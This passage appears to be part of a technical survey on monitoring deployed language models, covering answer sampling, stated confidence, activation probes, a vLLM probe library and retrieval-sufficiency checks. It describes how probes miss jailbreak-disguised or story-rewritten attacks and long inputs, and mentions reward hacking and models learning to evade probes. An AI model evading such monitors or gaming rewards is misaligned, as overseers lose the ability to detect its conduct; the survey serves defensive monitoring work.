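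Disagreement can also be harmless. One dataset includes the question "How many jurors sit in a criminal trial?" and lists 6, 7, 12 and 15 as correct answers because the number depends on the jurisdiction. A model that gives all four answers would set off an alarm without making a mistake.

### Checking the answer after every step

Another approach is to sample answers partway through the reasoning. In *Entropy Trajectory Shape Predicts LLM Reasoning Reliability* (March 2026), Zhao had a model write one solution and cut it into steps. After each step, the model finished the problem five times from that point, and Zhao computed the entropy of the five final answers. Zhao calls a chain of reasoning monotone if this entropy never rises by more than 0.01 nats from one step to the next. A chain with entropies of 1.05, 0.50 and 0 is monotone, but one with entropies of 0.50, 0.95 and 0 is not.

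| Model and benchmark | Monotone share of chains | Accuracy if monotone | Accuracy if not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, 300 GSM8K problems | 74% | 68.8% | 46.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, all 1,319 GSM8K problems | 68% | 93.2% | 81.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH-500 | 27% | 63.7% | 30.4% |
| Mistral 7B, 300 GSM8K problems | 40% | 72.3% | 37.6% |

In the 300-problem pilot, the number of times entropy rose predicted correctness, but the total fall in entropy from start to finish did not, perhaps because some chains settle quickly on a wrong answer. On the full GSM8K set, accuracy was 93% for chains with no rises, 86% with one and 72% with two.

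The gap between monotone and non-monotone chains appears in every row, but its size is uncertain. Overall accuracy on GSM8K was 63% in the pilot and about 90% in the full run. A random sample of 300 problems wouldn't differ that much by chance, so something in the setup or the grading probably changed. When Zhao repeated the experiment with three random seeds, the average gap was 9 points instead of 22.

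It is also unclear whether the method is worth the extra computation, since it takes about 25 short completions per question, or roughly 1,500 tokens. Zhao compared it with asking for three complete solutions and keeping the questions on which they agreed most. When both methods answered 74% of the questions, the three solutions got 70.6% right using about 830 tokens, while monotonicity got 68.8% right. Monotonicity does show where the reasoning went wrong, which voting can't. But the operator needs to see the reasoning and restart the model from the middle of it, and some closed reasoning models don't allow that.

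### Asking the model how sure it is

The check that takes the least compute is to ask the model for a probability along with its answer. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked for a letter from A to D and a probability from 0 to 100 on each multiple-choice question. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) asked for a probability for every option and rescaled the numbers if they didn't add up to one.

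*ConfidenceBench* uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better: an answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. Guessing among four options and always stating 25% scores 0.1875 on average. On 200 unpublished questions, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, close to the single human tester's 0.105. GPT-5 scored 0.117 at its standard reasoning setting. Five of the 15 models did worse than guessing, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was last at 0.367. The Brier score also rewards accuracy, so these figures don't measure calibration alone.

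Michael and colleagues tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. Like people, they were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. In one test, the models predicted a person's age at death and gave the probability that the prediction was within a given number of years. For a margin of one year, they stated 34% on average, but the true figure is below 10% according to life tables. Across the whole test, the average gap between confidence and the true probability was 0.037 for reasoning models and 0.150 for ordinary chat models.

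Evidence on newer reasoning models is mixed. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports average calibration errors of 0.12 to 0.13 for GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 when they filled gaps in proofs. GPT-5.2's error was below 0.01 at its highest confidence level.

A later OpenAI model did worse on questions about documents. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) asked models 41 questions about a folder of financial documents, three times each. GPT-5.6 Sol stated at least 90% confidence in all 123 answers, averaging 98.5%, but got 83% right. When Claude Fable 5 stated at least 90% confidence, it averaged 94.5% and was right 95% of the time. Its accuracy in that range fell to 89% when Sánchez added irrelevant documents. The grading program rejected some correct answers, such as "$8.4M" for "$8.4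 million", so the models are probably somewhat less overconfident than these figures suggest.

GPT-5.6 Sol's stated confidence hardly varies, so no threshold can separate its bad answers from its good ones. This is a bigger problem than always being 15 points too confident, which a business could correct for. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) found the same clustering in reasoning models, and argues that training a model only to get answers right does not make it calibrated. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes an extra training stage that improved stated confidence across 16 benchmarks, but a business that rents a closed model can't add that stage.

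The wording of the request matters too, at least for small models. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked Qwen2.5 models of up to 7 billion parameters to express their confidence as a number from 0 to 100, as one of five labels such as "fairly confident", and through a bet that gained 1 point for a right answer, lost 2 for a wrong one and allowed a pass. The three measures barely correlated, with coefficients between −0.07 and 0.25. The bet is worth taking whenever the chance of being right is above two thirds, but the models passed on 27% of the questions for which they had stated 90% confidence or more.

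Ghosh and colleagues also compared the five labels, converted to probabilities, with agreement among ten samples. The labels had a lower calibration error (0.037 against 0.070), but only because their probabilities stayed close to the average accuracy. Agreement had twice the resolution. Resolution measures how far a score separates questions the model tends to get right from those it tends to get wrong, so it matters more than calibration error for deciding which refunds to hold.

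Stated confidence doesn't always have the lower calibration error, though. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, found that it was worse calibrated than both token probabilities and agreement on multiple-choice questions. Lin and colleagues found that stated confidence doesn't consistently beat a simple baseline over long agent runs.

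### What the extra calls cost

| Check | Extra work per answer |
|---|---|
| Stated confidence | None if the model gives it with the answer, otherwise one call |
| Agreement among five answers | Four more answers |
| Semantic entropy over ten answers | Nine more answers and 18 to 90 entailment checks |
| Entropy after every step | About 25 short completions |

The shop can generate the extra answers in parallel, so customers may hardly notice the delay, but it pays for every token, including any reasoning. It can save money by stopping once a majority is clear. In Zhao's simulation of this, questions needed an average of 2.35 solutions instead of five. Pawar and colleagues tried 3 to 20 samples and got the best average results with ten, though the best number differed between datasets.

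Repeated sampling needs more care with an agent, because some of its actions have consequences. The shop should compare the ten proposed decisions before any of them reaches the payment tool, or it might pay the customer ten times.

### When every sample makes the same mistake

None of these checks can catch an error that the model repeats with confidence every time. Arana and colleagues found that 40 of the 101 errors in their study were of this kind. Tan and colleagues examined such errors in 2025 with fifteen samples per question. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) reports that, in their study, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 on errors where the samples varied and 0.46 where every sample repeated the same wrong answer.

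When a model reasons before answering, its remaining errors seem more likely to repeat across samples. Althoubi tested two sizes of Qwen3, a model whose reasoning can be switched on or off without changing its weights, on five benchmarks. In all ten comparisons, switching reasoning on raised the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem would match. For the larger model on MATH-500, that chance rose from 0.30 to 0.49. Part of the increase could have come from the reasoning mode failing on different problems, but the chance also rose when only problems that both modes got wrong were counted, in all nine comparisons that had enough of them. Reasoning also made errors rarer, and the share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right fell from 37% to 14% on average. Switching reasoning on should therefore reduce mistakes, but disagreement between samples will probably reveal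 a smaller share of those that remain.

In the refund case, all ten samples use the same input, with the clothing policy at the top. Only the model's random draws change, so the model may well approve the refund ten times. The shop could shuffle the policies between samples, which would expose an answer that depends on which policy comes first. Ding (2026), whose results Althoubi also summarises, changed the order of multiple-choice options, and the accuracy of the majority answer fell from 50% to 29%. Some of the earlier agreement therefore came from the position of the options. Shuffling won't help if the electronics policy is missing.

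A second opinion from another company's model helps only partly. Sánchez compared which questions models from six companies got right and found average correlations of 0.43 or 0.21, depending on the grading. Independent models would have a correlation of zero. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) also cites Ding's finding that confident errors recur across providers. Two models can also make the same mistake because they read the same wrong policy.

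## What can be read from a model's hidden activations?

When every sample makes the same mistake, an organization that runs the model on its own machines can still inspect the hidden activations, which the model already computes for every token. Researchers have trained probes on activations to detect invented facts, requests for help with cyberattacks, and conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm.

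### From an activation to a score

The hidden activations for one token at one layer form an activation vector. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, has 768 numbers per token, and larger models have thousands. The simplest kind of probe is a linear probe. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant and squashes the total into a score between 0 and 1:

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

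Here h is the activation vector, w is the list of weights and b is the constant. If h had only three numbers, (2.0, −1.0, 0.5), with weights (0.8, 0.3, −0.4) and a constant of −0.5, the total would be 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.6, and the score would be 0.65.

To find the weights, a team runs labelled texts through the model, saves the activations from one layer, and adjusts w and b until the scores match the labels as closely as possible. The model doesn't change. The labels can come from human experts or another language model, but a team can also work without labels. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, picked out single neurons in open-weight models that respond to harmful text. These neurons usually beat keyword search but did less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

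A probe needs very little computation. A linear probe on GPT-2 does 768 multiplications per token, while a second call to a large model sends the whole text through billions of parameters. The 768 multiplications don't include computing the activations, which takes no extra work only if the probe reads the model that is already serving the customer.

### Combining the scores of many tokens

A probe produces one score per token, so a monitor that judges a whole conversation has to combine the scores. It can take their mean, their maximum, or the highest average from a short window that slides along the text. It can also use attention, a weighted average in which a second set of learned weights determines how much each token counts.

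In an invented example, five tokens have totals of −2, −1, 4, 3 and −2 before squashing, where anything above zero raises an alarm. Their relative attention weights are 1, 1, 10, 6 and 2. A longer version has 95 more tokens, all harmless, each with a total of −1 and a relative weight of 1.

| Rule | Five tokens | With 95 harmless tokens added |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.40 | −0.93 |
| Attention | 2.55 | −0.38 |
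| Highest two-token average | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| Maximum | 4.00 | 4.00 |

The harmless tokens dilute the mean until it no longer triggers the alarm. They also dilute the attention-weighted average, because 95 small weights add up to more than a few large ones. The maximum is not diluted, but each extra token is another chance for a harmless word to score high by accident.

### Flagging invented names as the model writes them

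Some errors, such as a made-up court case in an otherwise accurate answer, occupy only a few tokens. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations token by token.

Obeso and colleagues asked five open-weight models for long, detailed answers. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web for each name, date or citation and marked it as supported or not. A human annotator agreed with 84% of a sample of 50 labels. As a second check, the researchers inserted known errors into paraphrased Wikipedia passages. The labelling process caught 81% of these errors but also flagged 16% of the unaltered details. Some of the probes' apparent mistakes are therefore probably mistakes in the labels.

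The probe reads a layer about 95% of the way through the model. The score for a name or date is the highest score of any token in it, because in "born in 2002" perhaps only the last digits are wrong. These are the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B:

| Diagnostic | LongFact (long factual answers) | HealthBench (medical answers) | TriviaQA (short answers) | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
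| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Probe with adapters | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.88 |

The paper's main comparison, 0.90 against 0.71 for semantic entropy, uses the probe with adapters. Adapters are small sets of extra weights added to the model's layers during training, so they change the model and can change what it writes. Obeso and colleagues limited the change with a training penalty, and a smaller Llama model kept its general abilities while its probe still reached 0.89. A plain linear probe does not change the model and still has most of the advantage over semantic entropy.

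The HealthBench result is the most convincing because the training data included no HealthBench questions. The MATH result is harder to interpret. Each solution's score is its highest token score, and wrong solutions tend to be longer, so length may account for part of the 0.86.

At a false-alarm rate of 10%, the linear probe detected 65% of the invented details in LongFact answers and the version with adapters detected 72%. Obeso and colleagues consider this insufficient for production. They also tried stopping the model and returning "I don't know" whenever a token's score crossed a threshold. Llama 3.3 70B normally attempted about 80% of a set of hard factual questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Stopping it raised that share, but reducing errors meaningfully also eliminated about half of the correct answers.

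Probes trained on short answers, which are much cheaper to label, scored about 0.10 AUROC lower on long answers than probes trained on long ones. A probe trained on one model could also check another model's text, usually with a loss of only 0.02 to 0.04. A business that rents a closed model could therefore run the replies through an open-weight model and probe that, though this requires an extra run. Checking worked less well when the model that wrote the text was larger than the one checking it, perhaps because the smaller model lacked the information needed to identify true statements.

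None of this would catch the wrong refund. The "60 days" in the model's reply comes from a real policy, and Obeso and colleagues trained these probes to detect conflicts with facts about the world, not answers that rely on the wrong document.

### Detecting conversations where mistakes are costly

Probes can also find conversations that deserve a closer look, whether or not the model has made a mistake. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes on layer 31 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B to recognise "high-stakes" conversations, in which the model's output could have serious real-world consequences.

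The training data was synthetic. GPT-4o generated situations, wrote user messages for them in varied tones and languages, and rated the stakes of each message from 1 to 10. McKenzie and colleagues removed messages with ratings that were uncertain or between 4 and 7. They also removed messages that a simple word-counting program could classify too easily, because early versions of the data had relied on words like "minor" or "trivial".

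On six other datasets, including medical notes and conversations about mental health, the probes had a mean AUROC above 0.91. Language-model monitors with 8 to 12 billion parameters performed similarly but used about a million times as much computation. Monitors built by prompting larger models, with 27 and 70 billion parameters, did better.

The test was easier than live traffic would be, because McKenzie and colleagues again removed the ambiguous cases, which are the hardest to classify. GPT-4o had labelled this data too, and people who checked a sample of the remaining labels mostly agreed with them. Even on these clearer cases, at a false-alarm rate of 1%, the best probe detected only 43% of high-stakes conversations, compared with 55% for the best language-model monitor.

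Hand-written examples revealed some of the mistakes. A question about leaving through "emergency exit doors" to collect a food delivery scored as high-stakes until McKenzie and colleagues deleted the word "emergency". Calling money laundering "responsible" could lower the score, and so could asking for a Barcelona itinerary before asking for help harassing people.

Adding just 32 labelled examples from the real deployment to the synthetic data improved the probes, and adding more made them outperform the best prompted monitor. A shop that wants to find risky refund conversations should label some of its own.

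McKenzie and colleagues also combined probes with language-model monitors in a cascade, where the probe, which takes little computation, scores every conversation and the language model scores only the uncertain ones. They ranked the conversations by probe score, sent those closest to the middle of the ranking to the language model and averaged the two scores. For most monitors, this gave better detection with the same computation, or the same detection with a half to a third of the computation. The cascade didn't beat the best result from the prompted 70-billion-parameter model, but it came close with much less computation.

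Mean and attention probes did best here, and probes that used the maximum did worse, which makes sense if the stakes depend on the whole conversation. Averaging works poorly when one harmful request is hidden in a huge file, a problem Google ran into with Gemini.

### What long inputs did to Gemini's probes

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash while it processes the user's input. The task is difficult because attackers and defenders ask similar questions. For example, someone who asks how the 2017 Equifax breach worked may be a student.

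Kramár and colleagues trained most of the probes on short requests and multi-turn conversations, then tested them on inputs that averaged more than 900,000 tokens. They made these inputs by placing a request before, after or between large collections of code. They also tested the probes on attacks disguised with known jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a model's safeguards) and on attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories.

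They chose each threshold on separate data by minimising a weighted error rate that counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack. False alarms get more weight because attacks are so rare that even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than there are attacks.

| Classifier | False alarms, long ordinary requests | Missed short attacks | Missed long attacks | Missed multi-turn attacks | Weighted error |
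|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 3.53% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 13.6% | 11.4% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 8.63% |
| Rolling attention probe | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.64% |
| AlphaEvolve probe | 1.7% | 9.7% | 4.8% | 32.1% | 2.53% |
| Attention probe, trained on long inputs | 1.2% | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 2.38% |
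| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 0.2% | 16.0% | 13.4% | 20.9% | 2.21% |

The mean probe missed nearly every long attack, and the attention probe missed 88% of them. The moving-average probe, which keeps the highest value of a running average, found almost all the long attacks but flagged 14% of long ordinary requests and 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

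The rolling attention probe, the design Kramár and colleagues selected, computes an attention-weighted average within each window of ten tokens and keeps the highest average. This prevents distant tokens from diluting a harmful passage and gives a single odd token less influence than a plain maximum would. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models repeatedly rewrite a program and keep the best versions, found another design that did about as well. Both designs handled long inputs after training only on shorter ones. Training an ordinary attention probe on long inputs also worked but cost 22 times as much.

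A probe's design affected its test error far more than its random starting point did. Kramár and colleagues trained each probe from 100 random starting points and kept the version with the lowest error on the separate data. This typically lowered the test error by 0.3 percentage points, whereas switching from the mean probe to the best design lowered it by about 4 points.

In Kramár and colleagues' results table, Flash and Pro have lower weighted errors than any probe, although the paper says that one probe outperforms all the language models. The probes beat the smaller Flash-Lite, at 3.71%, and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as the language models. The selected probe also raised fewer false alarms than Flash on harmless security questions, 7% against 14% for short ones.

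Despite the low weighted errors, the selected probe missed 42% of the attacks rewritten as stories, and Flash missed 21%. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do little against attackers who adapt to the defence.

### Passing uncertain cases to a language model

The Gemini study also tested a cascade with two thresholds. The system accepts requests that score below the lower threshold, flags those that score above the upper one, and sends the rest to a language model. A wider gap between the thresholds means more calls to the language model.

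When about 8% of cases went to Gemini 2.5 Flash and the probe decided the rest, the weighted error was lower than for either the probe or Flash alone. Kramár and colleagues also report that this kind of cascade can beat Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. Sending 8% of cases to Flash would only cut the cost to about a twelfth, so the lower figure presumably comes from sending Flash fewer or shorter requests.

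Sending more cases to Flash beyond the best point made the results worse, which suggests that the probe correctly classifies some clear cases that Flash gets wrong. But the error bars are wide and mostly overlap, and Kramár and colleagues chose the best point from the test results. The gain in accuracy is therefore less certain than the cost saving, which is well supported because it follows from making fewer calls.

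Google has put probes based on this work into its public Gemini products, which shows they are practical to run at scale. However, the paper's error rates come from test sets, not live traffic.

### Running a probe inside a live server

Most tools for reading activations were built for experiments on one text at a time, but a busy server processes tokens from many customers' requests in each pass through the model. With continuous batching, which the popular serving program vLLM uses, requests join or leave between passes, so row 7 of the activations might belong to the headphone customer in one pass and to someone else in the next.

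*Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes an open-source library that matches every row of activations to a request and a position in its text. Undercurrent does this using the records of vLLM's scheduler, which decides which tokens to process before each pass. Without this matching, a high score could stop the wrong customer's reply.

The library also has to read the right numbers. Researchers usually train probes on the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its result. For Llama-type models, vLLM keeps this total in two parts and adds them later. A program that copies only the first part gets very different numbers, but the probe still returns a score between 0 and 1, so people may not notice the error. Khatri's release test runs the same small models in vLLM and in a simpler program and checks that the activations match to within 0.1%.

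An operator can run each probe inline or asynchronously. An inline probe makes the model wait for its score and can stop the reply. An asynchronous probe works from a separate queue, so it can record a warning but can't stop the reply.

Inline probes slow the reply in proportion to the number of layers and tokens they read. Khatri measured the delay with GPT-2 on a laptop, where each token took about 47 milliseconds. Eight small neural-network probes added 1.28 milliseconds per token, or 2.7%. The same delay would be a larger share of the time per token on a graphics card, which generates tokens much faster, but Khatri has not measured it on one.

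Asynchronous probes can fall behind the model. When the queue is full, the operator can have the library discard the oldest activations, discard the newest, or make the model wait. Khatri tested a deliberately slow probe that took about twice as long per token as the model. When the library discarded either the oldest or the newest activations, the model kept its normal speed and the probe processed about half of the activations. When the model waited, the probe processed all of them, but the model generated tokens at less than half its normal speed. A team that discards activations should track how many are lost, because a probe that flags nothing may have missed the relevant tokens.

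### When the probe itself fails

A probe can crash or take too long, so the operator has to decide in advance what the system should do when that happens. A system that fails open continues as if the probe had found nothing, while one that fails closed stops the request. Khatri recommends failing open for quality monitors and failing closed for safety checks, where unchecked output would be worse than a reply that is cut off. The shop might let a probe for awkward wording fail open, but a probe that guards the payment tool should fail closed.

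In Undercurrent, the operator sets a time limit for an inline probe, such as 250 milliseconds, and chooses one of these two responses. But under vLLM, waiting for one probe holds up every request in the batch, so Khatri advises against using time limits this way on a server with many simultaneous requests.

After five failures in a row, the library's circuit breaker logs a warning and switches the probe to its default mode, which has no time limit. A check that the operator set to fail closed after 250 milliseconds then no longer does so, and a slow probe can delay replies longer than before. The warning should therefore go to someone who can fix the probe.

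Stopping a reply also takes a moment because vLLM finishes its current pass first. At least one more token usually appears after the alarm, and a few more under heavy load. This delay rarely matters in a chat reply, but it does matter for a tool call, so the shop's program should wait for the probe's score before it sends any money.

Khatri labels the vLLM connection experimental and has validated it only with a single model worker, so it isn't ready for large models that need several graphics cards. He also warns that a probe should never be the only safety control.

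### Why Anthropic wants to read activations

Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that monitors which read a model's outputs and written reasoning may become less effective as models do more of their work internally. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic already bases some production monitors on tools that translate activations into text, but its interpretability team doesn't yet consider these tools reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

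*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool made of two language models. The first turns an activation vector into a written description, and the second tries to rebuild the vector from that description. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so nobody has to label examples or decide in advance what to look for. Unlike a probe, which produces a number, this tool produces a paragraph that a person or another model has to read before a monitor can raise an alarm.

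Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports probes that detect reward hacking as it happens. Reward hacking means getting a high score by cheating on the task. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so independent tests would be useful. Any such probe can become unreliable if developers train a model not to trigger it, because the model may learn to change the activations the probe reads while keeping the behaviour.

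## How can a retrieval pipeline tell that its evidence is inadequate?

Token probabilities, repeated samples and activations all describe the model, but in the refund case the model may be working normally and the fault may lie in the documents it received. A monitor for a retrieval pipeline therefore also needs to check whether the search found relevant passages, whether those passages contain enough to answer the question, and whether the answer follows from them. Together, the results show where to look for the fault.

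| Relevant passages? | Enough to answer? | Answer follows? | Where to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Search: it returned off-topic pages, and the model answered anyway |
| Yes | No | No | Search or document store: a needed page is missing, and the model filled the gap |
| Yes | Yes | No | Generation: the model misread or ignored the passages |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Neither, unless a document is itself wrong or out of date |

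The search for the headphone customer returned both policies, so the passages were relevant and sufficient. The reply promised a refund that the electronics policy rules out, so the error occurred in generation, although a better ranking might have prevented it. If the store had no electronics policy, the same wrong reply would belong in the second row, and changing the model's instructions would not supply the missing policy.

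### What the search scores reveal

An embedding search converts the question and every stored passage into embeddings. It then ranks the passages by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. An operator who runs the search can get several diagnostics from it with almost no extra computation.

The simplest signal is the top similarity score, the score of the best-matching passage. The shop's monitor instead uses the gap between the two best scores. Another option is to run a different kind of search, such as BM25, a standard keyword method, and count how many passages appear in the top five results of both searches. The monitor can also measure how far a question's embedding lies from the average embedding of past questions that the pipeline handled well. If the shop starts selling furniture, questions about assembly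 will be far from that average. A large distance shows only that a question is unfamiliar, and the search may still have worked.

A fixed cut-off on the top retrieval score rarely works. BM25 adds points for each word that the question and passage share, so long questions tend to score higher than short ones. One embedding model may give unrelated texts a score of 0.1 where another gives them 0.7. Scores from a single embedding model also vary between questions and document collections. *Your Retriever Already Knows* (Veselý, Průšek and Franc, 2026) used one model to search a set of Czech nuclear regulations. The average top score was 0.41 for questions that the regulations could answer and 0.42 for questions on topics they didn't cover. In a second collection, failed searches averaged 0.47.

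The pattern of scores across the whole list is more useful. One measure divides the gap between the first and second scores by the gap between the first and tenth. If the shop's top two passages score 0.62 and 0.60 and its tenth scores 0.22, the ratio is 0.02 ÷ 0.40 = 0.05. If the second passage had scored 0.32, the ratio would be 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75. Adding a constant to every score, or doubling them all, leaves the ratio unchanged, so it depends less on the embedding model's scale.

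Veselý and colleagues trained a small classifier for each of eight subject areas to predict whether at least one of the top pages could answer the question by itself. Each classifier took 24 numbers as input, of which 19 describe the scores and five describe the question, such as its length. They trained each one on 1,000 to 1,750 labelled questions.

| Diagnostic | AUROC | Time per question |
|---|---|---|
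| Top similarity score | 0.59 | 0.007 milliseconds |
| Judge model that reads the pages | 0.65 | 6.3 seconds |
| Classifier on 24 numbers | 0.86 | 2 milliseconds |
| Classifier with the judge's score added | 0.86 | 6.3 seconds |

The judge's average confidence was 0.77 when the search had failed, only about 0.10 lower than when it had succeeded. It did much better on the nuclear regulations, with an AUROC of at least 0.83. The judge was a fairly small local model, and a stronger one could do better.

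The classifier needs labels from the subject area where it will be used. Its AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.71 on areas that were absent from its training data. On the nuclear regulations, it separated unanswerable questions from answerable ones with an AUROC of 0.93, because questions on missing topics tend to produce similar scores for all the retrieved pages. Among the answerable questions, it reached only 0.76 at predicting whether the right page was in the top five. A shop would therefore find it easier to detect a question about mortgages, which its documents don't cover, than a question about returns for which the returns policy ranked sixth. GPT-4o wrote all the questions about the regulations, so real questions may be harder.

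Agreement between two searches has less evidence behind it as a sign of adequate retrieval. Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, collected 3,149 questions on which either BM25 or an embedding search returned every passage needed, but not both. The embedding search succeeded on 80% of these questions in one dataset and 34% in another. Disagreement may therefore be a good reason to check the results, but it doesn't tell the operator which list to trust. The study used these questions for another purpose, so it gives no detection rate. Two searches can also agree and both be wrong, for example when the right document is missing.

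Search scores predict the quality of the final answer less well than they predict the quality of the search. *Predicting Retrieval Utility and Answer Quality in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Tian, Ganguly and Macdonald, 2026) tested five search diagnostics with three search systems on 3,610 factual questions, which Llama 3 8B answered. The rank correlation between a single diagnostic and answer quality ranged from −0.13 to 0.30, where 1 would mean identical rankings. NQC, a diagnostic based on the standard deviation of the scores (*Am I on the Right Track?*, 2025), had a correlation with answer quality of 0.12 when used with one search system and −0.13 with another. A team that changes its search component should therefore check again whether a high value predicts better or worse answers.

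### Relevant passages that don't contain the answer

A relevant passage can lead a model to a wrong answer. In an example from Tian and colleagues, the question was who had won the most MVP awards in the NBA, and the passage described a player who had won "the award a record six times" without naming him. The model correctly answered "Kareem Abdul-Jabbar" without the passage but answered incorrectly with it.

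*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a Google-led study that appeared at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2025, defines context as the passages in the model's input and calls it sufficient if it contains the information needed for a plausible, definitive answer. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to answer which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes the context sufficient.

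A monitor can use this definition at runtime because applying it doesn't require knowing the correct answer. However, context can be sufficient and still false. For example, last year's returns policy is sufficient for a question about returns, even if the shop has since changed the rules.

Joren and colleagues gave the definition and one worked example to Gemini 1.5 Pro, which matched human labels on 93% of 115 difficult cases. They also found that models declined fewer questions when given documents. The share declined fell from 84% to 52% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 100% to 19% for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

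These models answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly even when the context was insufficient, so blocking every such answer would have rejected many correct ones. The models sometimes remembered the answer, guessed correctly on a yes-or-no question, or lacked only one fact, which the passage supplied. Joren and colleagues therefore used a simple classifier to combine the sufficiency label with the model's own confidence, and declined the questions with the lowest scores. Among the questions answered, this raised the share of correct answers by 2% to 10%, though it didn't help the weakest model on the hardest dataset. Blocking every answer with insufficient context makes more sense for the shop, because no model is likely to remember a private refund policy.

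Telling a model to decline when its evidence is inadequate isn't reliable. Chen, Hua and Xiao told 12 open-weight models of up to 32 billion parameters to reply "unanswerable" if the retrieved passages lacked the answer. Each still answered between 40% and 99% of the questions with insufficient passages. Phi-4, which answered the fewest of these, also refused 18% of the questions it could have answered from its passages.

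Their alternative, called RINSE, scores the passages before the model writes anything. It adds up three checks:

- whether some passage matches each fragment of the question;
- whether any passage contains text that could serve as an answer, according to a small question-answering model;
- whether a probe on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, which reads the question and the five best passages together, gives a high score.

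The third check helps when the answer depends on facts from several passages. All three together take about 37 milliseconds on one graphics card.

The test measured how often a method gave a higher score to a case with sufficient passages than to a paired case without them. RINSE did so 84% of the time, compared with 78% for GPT-6 Luna and 56% for semantic entropy computed with a small model. The lead over GPT-6 Luna is smaller than it looks because that model could only answer yes or no, so it gave both cases the same label in 26% to 57% of pairs. Each tie counted as half a success.

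A shop also has to choose a single threshold for all questions, which is harder than comparing two versions of a case. When Chen, Hua and Xiao put RINSE with a fixed threshold in front of the 12 models, the share of insufficient cases that the models answered fell only from 64% to 51%, but the share of sufficient cases that they answered also fell, from 86% to 78%.

A team should test its sufficiency check on passages that are related to the question but don't answer it. On one dataset, counting the words shared by question and passage distinguished answerable questions from unrelated ones 99% of the time, but from unanswerable questions that people had written about the passage itself only 57% of the time. The shop should test with the returns page for the wrong product rather than a random page about gift cards.

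The wrong product's page is also harder for the model to handle than missing evidence. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) cites a test on small models in which instructing the models to decline worked well when the evidence was missing but not when it was misleading.

*Knowing When the Evidence Is Enough* (2026) presents a program that uses logic to identify missing evidence, which a sufficiency score can't do. The program treats passages as sufficient if the answer follows from the facts they state through a chain of simple if-then rules. To decide on the headphones, the shop needs the purchase date, the fact that headphones are electronics, and the 30-day limit. If the limit is missing, the program declines to answer and lists the limit as an open requirement, so the next search can look for it. The program's guarantee holds only if it has identified the requirements correctly.

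### Checking each claim against each passage

Sufficiency concerns the passages alone, so a monitor still has to check what the model wrote. Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *SURE-RAG*, describe a method with five steps:

1. **Split the answer into claims.** "You have 60 days to return your headphones, and the refund takes a week" contains two.
2. **Score each claim against each passage.** A small language model called DeBERTa estimates the probabilities that the passage supports the claim, refutes it or does neither.
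3. **Aggregate the scores.** The program records how many claims have support, the strongest support and refutation, how far the passages disagree and, optionally, how uncertain the search was. A logistic regression turns these numbers into probabilities for three labels: supported, refuted and insufficient.
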